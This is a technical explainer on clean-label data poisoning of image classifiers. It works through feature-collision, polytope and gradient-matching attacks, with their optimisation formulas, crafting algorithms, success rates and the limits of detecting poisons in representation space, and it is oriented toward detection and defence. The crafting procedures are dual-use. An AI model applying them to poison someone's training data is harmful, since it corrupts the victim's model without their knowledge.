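# Detecting clean-label and feature-collision poisons in representation space

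## What is a clean-label poison, and what does a representation show of it?

A clean-label poison is a training example whose content an attacker has altered so that a model trained on it makes mistakes where the attacker wants, while its label still looks correct to a person. It is a form of data poisoning, which means attacking a machine-learning model through its training data.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) altered fifty photographs of frogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They did this partly by blending a faint copy of one airplane photograph into each frog photograph, and they kept the label "frog" on all fifty. Then they retrained an image classifier on the usual data plus the fifty altered frogs. For 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, the retrained classifier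 labeled the airplane a frog. The airplane photograph itself was unaltered and was never in the training data.

The airplane photograph is the *target* of the attack, and "airplane" is its *true class*. "Frog" is the *base class*, the label that the poisons carry and that the attacker wants the model to give the target.

A mislabeled backdoor is a cruder way to achieve a similar result. The US standards institute NIST (2025) names BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, as the first attack of this type. In the frog and airplane example, the attacker would stamp a small square on some photographs of airplanes, label them "frog" and add them to the training set. The classifier would learn to associate the square with "frog" and then classify almost any picture bearing the square as a frog. These poisons are called *dirty-label* because their labels are wrong. An annotator who reviews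 the data will find an airplane labeled "frog" and can remove it, but has no such reason to remove a slightly grainy frog labeled "frog".

In a *clean-label backdoor*, the poisons keep their true labels but still train the model to react to a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds to inputs at test time. The poisoned frogs above are *triggerless*. They target one chosen image, which the attacker never needs to alter, but the attack is closely tied to that image. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran the frog attack under conditions close to the original in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, it worked in 92% of trials, but in only 7% once they flipped the target image horizontally.

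### Features, and why a class gathers in one place

A typical image classifier has two parts. All layers but the last form the *feature extractor*, a function *h* that turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*), its feature vector. In one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, this vector has 2,048 entries. The space of all such vectors is the *feature space*, and "representation" here means an image's position in it. The second part is the last layer, which has one weight vector *w* and one offset *b* per class. It computes the score *w*·*h*(*x*) + *b* for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

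The *decision boundary* between frogs and airplanes is the set of points where the two scores tie:

(*w*_frog − *w*_airplane)·*h* + (*b*_frog − *b*_airplane) = 0

This boundary is flat in feature space but irregular in pixel space, because *h* is not linear. That is one reason to look for poisons among features rather than pixels.

Since the last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, training lowers the error largely by changing the earlier layers until they send all frogs in roughly one direction and all airplanes in another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far this goes. They trained three families of networks on seven image datasets and kept training well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Within each class, the spread of feature vectors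 around their average shrank toward zero. The class averages moved to equal distances from one another, and the last layer's decisions came to match those made by picking the class with the nearest average.

Most detectors that use representations assume that images of the same class cluster together, so they treat a frog image far from the other frogs as suspect. Papyan and colleagues measured this clustering on the training images, after long training on ordinary data. An extractor that has never trained on frogs may not cluster them as tightly.

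A feature collision attack exploits the same geometry. The attacker searches for small pixel changes that move a frog image's feature vector close to the target airplane's, while the image still looks like a frog.

### Three ways to train the victim

How much harm a poison does depends heavily on which layers the victim trains after the poison has entered the data.

- In *linear transfer* the victim takes a finished feature extractor, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer. The poison's feature vector stays exactly where the attacker put it.
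- In *fine-tuning of all layers* the victim starts from a finished network but lets every layer change, so feature vectors can move.
- In *from-scratch training* the victim starts all layers from random weights, and the feature space in which the attacker prepared the poison never exists in the victim's network.

Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish on top of a frozen feature extractor, and a single poison was enough in all 1,099 of their trials. They point out that this setup favored the attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could always fit the poison. When they fine-tuned all layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned frog failed, which is why the example above has fifty.

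Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the same tests on several attacks using CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The table gives success rates for three triggerless attacks. Bullseye Polytope, which is related to feature collision, surrounds the target with several poisons. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them changes the weights in the same way as training on the mislabeled target would.

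| Attack | Linear transfer, attacker has the victim's extractor | Linear transfer, attacker has a different one | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The last column averages over three network designs, but the attacker could use only one of them, so some of the drop comes from not knowing the victim's network rather than from the training setting. Even so, collisions work mainly in transfer learning. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed gradient matching for victims who train from scratch.

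### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker in this literature can change the pixels of a small share of the training images but not their labels, which someone else assigns. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic example, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it. Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. The attacker can alter a few training images, which pass a cursory inspection and receive their correct labels. The scanner then performs normally, both in validation and in use, until that bag arrives.

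Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim's network. NIST calls them white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. Geiping and colleagues mostly assume a gray-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture but not its random starting weights or the order of its training data. An attacker without the victim's network has to craft poisons on a *surrogate network* and hope they also work on the victim's. They often don't, as the fall from 85% to 8.5% in the table shows.

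The first of two limits on the alteration is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. Common values are 8 and 16; a budget of 8 lets each pixel shift by about 3% of its range. The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the label still look correct to a person, but it doesn't establish that human inspectors miss such poisons. A limit is still needed, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks published as clean-label visibly distorted the images when run with their original settings, including one of a cat that was no longer recognizable.

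The second number is the share of the training data that the attacker poisons. On CIFAR-10 the usual figure is 1%, or 500 of the 50,000 images. Geiping and colleagues succeeded on ImageNet, which is far larger, by poisoning 0.1% of the images with ε = 8. Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend.

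All of this assumes that an outsider can get altered images into someone else's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can be done inexpensively. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The attacker cannot edit the captions, which are stored in the published list, and so controls the images but not the labels, as the clean-label setting assumes.

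In a simulation on their own copy of the data, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. This is limited evidence about clean-label poisons, because the owner of a domain can serve any picture, including one that plainly does not fit its caption. The work shows that an attacker can alter training data, but not whether subtly altered pictures would be as effective at that scale. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted checks that detect changed images.

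The defender knows less than the attacker. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who has the poisoned dataset but does not know the number of poisons, the target image, the base class, the size of ε or the attack that produced the poisons.

### Four numbers for judging a detector

The detectors discussed here remove suspicious examples before the final training run. *Recall* is the share of all poisons removed. *Precision* is the share of removed examples that are poisons. Two other measures describe the model trained on the remaining examples. *Attack success rate* is the share of trials (for a backdoor, the share of triggered inputs) in which the model predicts the base class; predicting a third class does not count as a success. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.

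The detectors in the following table are invented. Each screens 50,000 training images, 500 of which are poisons. Without a detector, the attack succeeds 80% of the time and the model has a clean accuracy of 94%.

| Detector | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Recall | Precision | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 19,510 | 98% | 2% | 4% | 86% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 76% | 94% |
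| C | 475 | 425 | 95% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| D | 300 | 300 | 60% | 50% | 5% | 94% |

Detector A has the best recall and the lowest attack success, but only by discarding two fifths of the data. B never flags a clean image, but it is useless. C finds far more poisons than D, yet the attack on C's cleaned data still works nearly half the time, because in this invented case the 25 poisons it missed were strong ones. D faced an attack that needed most of its poisons in place.

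Real results show the same gaps. Han and colleagues tested their own method, SAGE, and an older one, EPIC, against gradient matching at ε = 16, and both cut attack success to 5%. SAGE removed about 897 images, including 480 of the 500 poisons, while EPIC removed about 20,174, including only 60 poisons. Deleting that many images at random would have caught about 200, so something other than detection must account for EPIC's low attack success. In their backdoor tests, a third method, FLARE, cut attack success to between 5% and 10%, but clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%, compared with about 95% for undefended models. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poisons while attack success fell from 30% to 10%, much as with detector D. However, there were only 20 trials, so this was a fall from six successes to two.

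Attack success also varies widely between attacks, which an average doesn't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against 100 airplane photographs, once for each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every run and 17% worked in fewer than four runs out of ten. A detector tested on only a few hard targets will therefore look better than it is.

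### A right label and a wrong neighborhood

An annotator who compares the poisoned image with its label will accept the label, because the picture does show a frog. With a feature extractor, the label can also be checked against the image's feature vector. Under the network that the attacker used to make the collision, the poisoned frog's vector lies among the airplanes, so it does not match the label, and a classifier trained only on clean data would classify the image as an airplane.

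But whether a poison's label and vector disagree depends on the network. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all layers on a single poisoned frog image, its vector moved back among those of the other frogs and so matched its label again.

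## How does a feature collision make a model misclassify one image?

To make a poisoned frog, the attacker needs an image that the feature extractor places next to the target airplane but that a person still sees as a frog. Shafahi and colleagues put both requirements into one formula and searched for the image *x* that makes its value smallest:

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*_t)‖² + β‖*x* − *x*_b‖²

Here *x*_t is the target and *x*_b is the *base image*, the frog photograph that the attacker starts from. The first term is the squared distance in feature space between the altered image and the target. The second is the squared distance in pixels between the altered image and the base image. A larger β keeps the altered image closer to the original photograph but leaves its feature vector further from the target's.

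The search starts from the base image and repeats two steps. Step one is ordinary gradient descent on the feature distance: it changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that brings the two feature vectors together fastest. Call the result *x̂* and the step size λ. Step two pulls the image back toward the frog:

*x* ← (*x̂* + λβ*x*_b) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of *x̂* and the base image. If λβ were 0.01, each round would undo about 1% of the difference from the original frog. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues ran at most 1,000 rounds and stopped early once the two feature vectors were less than 3 units apart. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance in feature space between any two of their training images.

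An attacker can also drop the second term and clip every pixel to within a perturbation budget ε of the base image. Shafahi and colleagues got the same results this way with ε = 2, a change too small to see. Most later comparisons use the clipped version.

### With a frozen extractor, the boundary turns

In linear transfer, the poison's feature vector lies among the airplanes but its label is "frog", so the old boundary misclassifies the poison. The feature extractor is frozen, so training can correct this error only by moving the boundary. The boundary turns until the poison is on the frog side, and the target, whose feature vector is almost the same, ends up there too. The target is not in the training set, so training does not correct its misclassification.

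How close the poison has to be follows from the formula for the boundary. Write *s*(*z*) for the frog score minus the airplane score at a feature vector *z*. After training, *s* is positive at the poison. Moving away from the poison by a distance *d* can lower *s* by at most *d* times the length of the vector *w*_frog − *w*_airplane. The target is therefore certain to score higher as a frog than as an airplane if

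‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*_t)‖ < *s*(*h*(*x*)) / ‖*w*_frog − *w*_airplane‖

The right-hand side is the poison's distance from the new boundary. If the boundary moves only just past the poison, the target can still be on the airplane side, even when it is close to the poison.

In the dog-and-fish experiment, one poison was enough in all 1,099 trials, and retraining moved the boundary well past it. The retrained classifier gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Shafahi and colleagues found that adding the poison to the training data rotated the last layer's weight vector by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. Accuracy on other test images was 99.5% without the poison and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points with it, and by at most 0.4.

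The weight vector can turn by 23 degrees without ruining the classifier, as it would in a two-dimensional drawing, because the last layer has more weights than there are training images. The vector can change in at least 248 directions without affecting the score of any clean training image, and training can normally use those directions to fit the poison's label.

### When all layers train, the poison returns to its class

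The single poisoned frog image failed when Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, because training moved its feature vector back among those of the other frogs. The target's vector stayed among those of the airplanes, and the decision boundary hardly moved.

Their explanation is that a collision exploits imperfections in the early layers, which respond to the altered pixels as if they belonged to an airplane. When all layers can change, training on this image with the label "frog" corrects those imperfections and so undoes the collision.

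Screening a dataset by training a network on it and then checking where that network places each image can miss the poison. If all layers were trained, the poison's feature vector may have come to agree with its label, which removes the collision. The collision is still visible through an extractor that has not trained on the poison, such as the one from which fine-tuning started.

It might seem that a poison which returns to its class is harmless, so that missing it costs nothing. That holds for the single frog, but not for the attack with fifty poisoned frogs, which often succeeds even though those poisons return to their class as well. Shafahi and colleagues made them from fifty different photographs, and added the faint copy of the target, or watermark, before searching for a collision:

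*x*_b ← 0.3*x*_t + 0.7*x*_b

To classify the target correctly, the network would have to find features that separate it from all fifty poisons at once, even though each poison contains a faint copy of it. In the plots of successful attacks, training moved the poisons back toward the frogs, and the target moved with them, while the boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. With a frozen extractor, the attack works because the boundary moves past the target. In full fine-tuning, the target instead crosses the boundary and ends up in the same region as the poisons and the clean frogs. The evidence is a handful of plots that flatten about 190 dimensions onto a plane, made with a network that was only 74.5% accurate. They show that the effect occurs, but not how many poisons it would hide from a given detector.

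With fifty poisons, about 60% of attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded. Success rose with the number of poisons and fell when the watermark was fainter. The attack worked 70% of the time against the fifty airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% against random airplanes. For one target, Shafahi and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time. It failed when they made all the poisons from the same frog image, skipped the collision search, or left out the watermark.

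These rates depend on conditions that favor the attacker. A 30% watermark can shift a pixel by as much as 76 levels out of 255, far more than the usual limits of 8 or 16. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the attack, which succeeded in 92% of trials, and then changed one condition at a time. Success fell to 51% when they trained the original network with a more common optimizer and with randomly cropped and flipped images, to 7% when they limited the change to 8 levels per pixel, and to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network.

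### Surrounding the target

A plain collision also depends on the attacker having the right feature extractor. Two images that nearly coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can craft each poison to collide with the target in several surrogate networks, but this requires matching hundreds or thousands of feature values per network. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that the search then tends to make parts of the target visible in the poison. When they altered pictures of hooks to collide with a picture of a fish, one of the hooks acquired a fish tail.

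They looked for a weaker requirement that would still force the error, and found it in a property of linear classifiers. Suppose that a last layer labels *k* poisons "frog", and that their feature vectors are *z*₁ to *z*_k. Against any other class, the difference in scores *s* is then positive at every one of them. Now take any weighted average *z* = *c*₁*z*₁ + … + *c*_k*z*_k, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Because *s* is a linear function plus a constant,

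*s*(*z*) = *c*₁*s*(*z*₁) + … + *c*_k*s*(*z*_k)

which is also positive. If the difference is 3 at one poison and 1 at another, it is 2 halfway between them. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the poisons: a line segment for two poisons, a triangle for three, and in general a solid with flat faces, called a convex polytope. Any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "frog" must label everything in their hull "frog".

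Lying inside the hull is also necessary to guarantee the error. If the target lies outside, a flat boundary can be drawn between it and the closest point of the hull, at right angles to the line joining them. All the poisons are then on one side and the target is on the other, so at least one linear classifier can fit every poison's label and still classify the target correctly.

This lets the attacker place poisons much farther from the target. Two poisons can each lie 10 units from the target, in opposite directions, and still force the mistake, whereas a single poison 3 units away may not. A defender who searches for images with nearly identical feature vectors could therefore miss the poisons.

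The resulting attack, Convex Polytope, uses *m* surrogate extractors *h*₁ to *h*_m and looks for poisons *x*₁ to *x*_k and weights *c*_ij that minimize

½ Σ_i ‖*h*_i(*x*_t) − Σ_j *c*_ij *h*_i(*x*_j)‖² / ‖*h*_i(*x*_t)‖²

For each surrogate *i*, the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and each poison must stay within ε of its base image. The formula measures how far the target is from a weighted average of the poisons. Dividing by the squared length of the target's vector stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the poisons, clips their pixels to stay within ε of the base images, and repeats.

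Zhu and colleagues altered five ship photographs among 500 fine-tuning images so that the victim would classify a frog as a ship. They used 18 surrogates and changed each pixel by at most about 25 levels. Across eight victim networks with frozen extractors, plain collisions never succeeded more than half the time, while Convex Polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more on most. When the victim fine-tuned all layers, the attack almost never worked if the hull enclosed the target only in the last feature layer. Building hulls in several layers of each surrogate at once raised success above 60% against victims whose architecture was among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose design differs a good deal from the surrogates', remained very hard to attack.

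### Putting the target in the center

Convex Polytope has a weakness that is visible in its formula. Once the target is just inside the hull, the value is zero and the search has no reason to continue. The target tends to remain near the edge, and in the victim's somewhat different feature space it may fall outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, removed the search for weights and set each of them to 1/*k*:

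½ Σ_i ‖*h*_i(*x*_t) − (1/*k*) Σ_j *h*_i(*x*_j)‖² / ‖*h*_i(*x*_t)‖²

The poisons and the budget are the same as before. This value reaches zero only when the average of the poisons' vectors equals the target's vector, which puts the target at the hull's center of mass.

Fixing the weights also saves time, because finding them was the slowest part. A full run for five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. A slower version averages each poison's features over three randomized passes through each surrogate. With frozen extractors, it took 88 minutes and beat Convex Polytope by about 7 percentage points. When all layers were trained, it beat Convex Polytope by about 27 points and took 98 minutes, compared with 15 for the basic version and 1,180 for Convex Polytope. To check that centering was responsible for the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed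 but unequal weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were more even, especially against architectures that were not among the surrogates.

The geometric guarantee holds only if the victim classifies the poisons as their labeled class. In these tests the fine-tuned victims put only about 84% of the poisons in the base class. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failures to clean images of the true class that lay close to the target. Because of these images, the victim still assigned that region of feature space to the true class, sometimes including a few poisons. Success rose from 28% with three poisons to 58% with ten, but it stayed at around 40% when the alteration budget was raised from about 13 levels per pixel to 76.

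They also tried to make the attack work beyond one exact photograph by replacing the single target vector with the average of the vectors for several photographs of the same car from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 points, to about 50%, with the same number of poisons and a frozen extractor. This makes an attack on a physical object more plausible than it seemed from the tests with a flipped target.

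### How much depends on the victim's features

All three attacks work only if the victim's feature space resembles the attacker's. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured this dependence under the same conditions for each attack. The attacker has one network and can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, and the target image and base class are chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, the victim trains a last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the same poisons on more feature extractors, including one with the attacker's architecture but different weights. The table shows the success rates.

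| Victim | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacker's own extractor | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture, different weights | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, four other architectures | 4–7% | 4–8% | 6–9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, attacker's own extractor | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, other architectures | 2% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% |

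The second row is the most informative, because it shows that knowing the victim's architecture barely helped the attacker. The attack depends on the particular set of weights. Some of the other figures are less certain. For example, an appendix to the benchmark gives 16% and 24% for the first two attacks in the top row, though this doesn't change their order.

Aghakhani and colleagues achieved 40% or more on unfamiliar extractors, well above the rates in the table, but their attacker had 18 surrogates instead of one, three times the pixel budget, and surrogates trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. When the surrogates and the victim had no training images in common, success dropped to between 20% and 25%. Using more surrogates also helped in the benchmark. With 100 poisons, crafting on several architectures at once raised the success of plain collisions on unfamiliar extractors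 from 5% to 33%, and that of Convex Polytope from 2.5% to 28%. A determined attacker without the victim's network can therefore succeed more often than the table suggests, but still much less often than one who has it. Many victims build on published extractors, which any attacker can download.

In more recent tests where the attacker has the extractor, Bullseye Polytope consistently succeeds more often than plain collisions. Han and colleagues poisoned 500 images of the full CIFAR-10 training set. Without a defense, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, while plain collisions succeeded in 15% at ε = 8 and 35% at ε = 22. Xu and colleagues found that success also depends heavily on the target. They ranked test images by how reliably clean networks classified them throughout training, and kept only those that every clean network classified correctly at the end. Plain collisions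 succeeded on 1.2% of the most reliably classified targets and 28.4% of the least reliably classified ones, compared with 49.8% and 94.7% for Bullseye Polytope.

Against victims who train from scratch on CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded in less than 3% of the benchmark's trials. Success again varied by target. Xu and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope never worked on the most reliably classified images, but worked about two thirds of the time on the least reliably classified ones. Some of those successes may not be due to the attack, since clean networks often misclassify such images anyway.

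The 44% for Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet is the exception. It comes from 11 successes in 25 trials, so the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Han and colleagues later got 30% in 20 trials, so the effect is probably real but may be smaller. The poisons' share of the base class may partly explain the high rate. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the 250 poisons make up half of the base class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. Other factors must also matter, because Xu and colleagues used only 50 poisons and still saw average success rates between 34% and 75%, depending on the group of targets and the base class. Their networks also fitted this dataset poorly, so many images may have been close enough to a decision boundary for a small change to misclassify them. Gradient matching, which does not rely on a collision, reached 32% in the same benchmark.

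## How does gradient matching poison a model without a collision?

Collisions mostly fail against a victim who trains from scratch. To attack such a victim, the attacker has to plan for the training run itself and choose pixel changes that leave the finished network misclassifying the target. This is a two-level optimization problem, a minimization with another one inside it:

choose Δ to minimize *L*(*x*_t, *y*_b; θ(Δ)),

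where θ(Δ) minimizes (1/*N*) Σ_i *L*(*x*_i + Δ_i, *y*_i; θ)

The loss *L*(*x*, *y*; θ) is large when a network with weights θ gives image *x* a low probability of having label *y*. Δ_i is the change to training image *i*. It is zero for clean images and at most ε per pixel for poisons. In the first line, the attacker seeks a low adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target *x*_t under the base-class label *y*_b. The second line is the victim's ordinary training on *N* images.

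To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how the final weights would respond to a change in each poisoned pixel. On CIFAR-10, training takes roughly 100,000 steps, each dependent on the one before, and the attacker would have to differentiate back through all of them. The usual software for this stores every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a toy problem. Even an exact result would describe a different training run from the victim's, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the images.

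The first of these difficulties has since eased. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients through whole training runs by saving a few intermediate states and recomputing the rest. With standard training recipes, these gradients were often infinite and generally no help. They became useful only after changes such as moving the normalization layers and scaling the network's output. Engstrom and colleagues then used them to poison CIFAR-10, lowering a classifier's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. They did not try to make a model misclassify one chosen image with clean-label poisons, so the approximations below remain the relevant attacks here.

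### MetaPoison looks two steps ahead

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) gave the first approximation of a full training run that worked against networks trained from scratch. The attacker takes a partly trained network, trains it for two steps on data that include the poisons, measures the adversarial loss, and changes the poisoned pixels to lower it.

Poisons made this way on one network worked only on that network at that stage of its training. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 networks at different early stages, from untrained to about 23 epochs (full passes through the data). After each change to the poisons, every network trained for one more epoch, and any network that passed the end of that range restarted from new random weights. The victims trained for 200 epochs. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success ranged from 40% to 90% across network designs and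 pairs of classes, while poisons made by feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. The attack had some extra freedom, however, because it could shift an image's colors slightly on top of the usual ε = 8.

The method requires a lot of computation. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU) with a small network. Geiping and colleagues put the total at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of training, and estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way for a ResNet-18 would take over 500 GPU-days.

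### Copying the direction of one gradient

Gradient matching starts from an attack that the clean-label rules forbid. If the attacker could add the target airplane to the training set with the label "frog", the victim would simply learn it. At each training step this mislabeled image would contribute a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

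*g*_t = ∇_θ *L*(*x*_t, *y*_b; θ)

Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The attacker can't insert the mislabeled airplane, but *P* altered frog images would have the same effect if their average gradient equaled *g*_t at every setting the victim's weights pass through during training.

That is too much to ask, because gradients change enormously in length over the course of training. Geiping and colleagues keep only the direction. They measure it with the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Write *g*_p for the sum of the poisons' gradients:

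*g*_p = Σ_i ∇_θ *L*(*x*_i + Δ_i, *y*_b; θ)

The attacker then minimizes

*B*(Δ) = 1 − ⟨*g*_t, *g*_p⟩ / (‖*g*_t‖ ‖*g*_p‖)

Direction is enough because of what a single training step does. If the victim moves the weights by −α*g*, where *g* is the training gradient and α a small step size, the adversarial loss changes by approximately

−α⟨*g*_t, *g*⟩ = −α ‖*g*_t‖ ‖*g*‖ cos(angle between them)

It falls whenever the cosine is positive. The lengths only affect how fast.

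Consider an invented model with two weights, where the mislabeled target has the gradient (−2, 0). Two poisons have these gradients:

- Poison A: (−1, −3)
- Poison B: (−1, 3)

Each poison's gradient is at an angle of about 72 degrees to the target's gradient, a cosine of 0.32. The two poisons' gradients are even less alike, with a cosine of −0.8. But their sum is (−2, 0), exactly the target's gradient, so *B* is zero. With a step size of 0.1, training on both poisons moves the first weight by 0.2, leaves the second unchanged, and lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.4. Even a defender who had the target's gradient would find nothing that clearly pointed to the target by examining the poisons one at a time.

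In a real network, *B* covers millions of weights across all layers, while a feature collision concerns only the output of the last feature layer. The two attacks are similar when the feature extractor is frozen. Only the last layer's weights are then trained, and an image's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the network's error on each class. Matching gradients in that case is much like aligning the average of the poisons' feature vectors with the target's, as Bullseye Polytope does. When all layers are trained, an altered frog can shift the early layers' weights in the direction the attacker wants without its own feature vector landing near the airplane's.

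### The algorithm

The attack needs one network that has already trained on clean data. Its weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Compute the target's gradient under the base-class label.
2. Choose *P* images of the base class and add random changes within ε.
3. Randomly shift, crop and flip each poison, as the victim will probably do during training, and compute *B*.
4. Change the pixels a little to lower *B*, and clip them to stay within ε. Return to step 3 until there have been 250 rounds.
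5. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest *B*.

Step 3 raised the poisons' success rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.5% to 91% against victims who shifted and flipped their training images. Stopping after 50 rounds lowered it to 40%. Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions lowered it to 61%, although that version worked better on very narrow networks.

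The calculation takes little compute because it involves only the poisons and one fixed set of weights. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours. They made the poisons with publicly available pretrained networks instead of training an ImageNet classifier themselves.

### What the theory assumes

*Witches' Brew* includes a proposition about when gradient matching should work. It assumes that the victim trains by plain gradient descent and that the adversarial loss is smooth and cannot fall forever. If the training gradient is at less than 90 degrees to the adversarial loss's gradient, a small enough training step lowers the adversarial loss. The closer the angle is to 90 degrees, the smaller the step must be. If from some point on the angle stays below 90 degrees by at least a fixed margin, the adversarial loss eventually levels off where its gradient is zero. The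 proposition doesn't guarantee that the loss will then be low enough for the model to classify the target as a frog.

Its strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned for almost all of training. The attacker aligns them at a single setting of the weights, and the victim starts from a different one. The training gradient also comes from the entire dataset, of which the attacker controls perhaps 1%. In the two-weight example, if clean images contribute a gradient of (1, 1), the total is (−1, 1) and the adversarial loss still falls. If they contribute (3, 0), the total is (1, 0) and the loss rises, even though both poisons are perfectly matched.

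Whether the alignment lasts has to be measured, and Geiping and colleagues did so while training a ResNet-18. With clean data, the average cosine similarity started positive and then turned negative, as expected when a network is learning to recognize airplanes. With poisoned data, it stayed positive until the end of training.

### How well it works

Geiping and colleagues compared objectives by substituting the formulas from Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs into their own procedure and keeping the rest the same. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, used ten targets, and trained eight victim models from scratch for each. The last column shows the complete MetaPoison attack.

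| Victim | Gradient matching | Bullseye objective | Poison Frogs objective | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ε = 16 | 90% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 42.5% |
| Six-layer network, ε = 32 | 86% | 79% | 52.5% | 35% |

The second row shows an exception to the rule that collisions fail when the victim network is trained from scratch. They often succeed if the network is shallow and the budget is large. MetaPoison's result in that row is for ε = 16, where it did better than at 32. On the deeper network, the gap is far larger than the standard errors, which are about 4 percentage points or less for the three objectives.

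At ε = 8 the attack is weaker and depends more on knowing the victim's architecture. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of the benchmark's trials against another ResNet-18, 36% against a MobileNet-V2 and 8% against a VGG11. Making the poisons on six networks, two of each design, raised the VGG11 rate to 35% and the other two rates slightly. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting against a ResNet-18 and got higher rates of 75% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 16 and 100% at ε = 22. In the original tests, accuracy on ordinary test images was about 92% with or without the poisons, so a victim who checks only accuracy won't notice the attack.

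On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05% of them at ε = 8 made a ResNet-18 misclassify eight of ten targets, with one training run per target. Poisoning 0.1% also worked against other common model designs, again tested on ten targets with one run each. A harder test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing how. There the attacker needed ε = 32, and in five runs on one target, the wrong label was always among the model's top five guesses but came first only once.

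### What is left in feature space

A detector that looks for collisions will miss poisons that don't approach the target. Geiping and colleagues measured how far each image of the base class lay from the class average and from the target in a victim's feature space. Poisons and clean images had similar distributions of distances, and the poisons did not gather around the target.

They also ran an outlier filter, which they describe only as anomaly filtering, on data from six attacks at ε = 16. Removing 500 images caught 248 poisons on average, compared with 200 for random removal. Removing 1,000 caught 467, compared with 400. They conclude that this kind of detection is close to random guessing.

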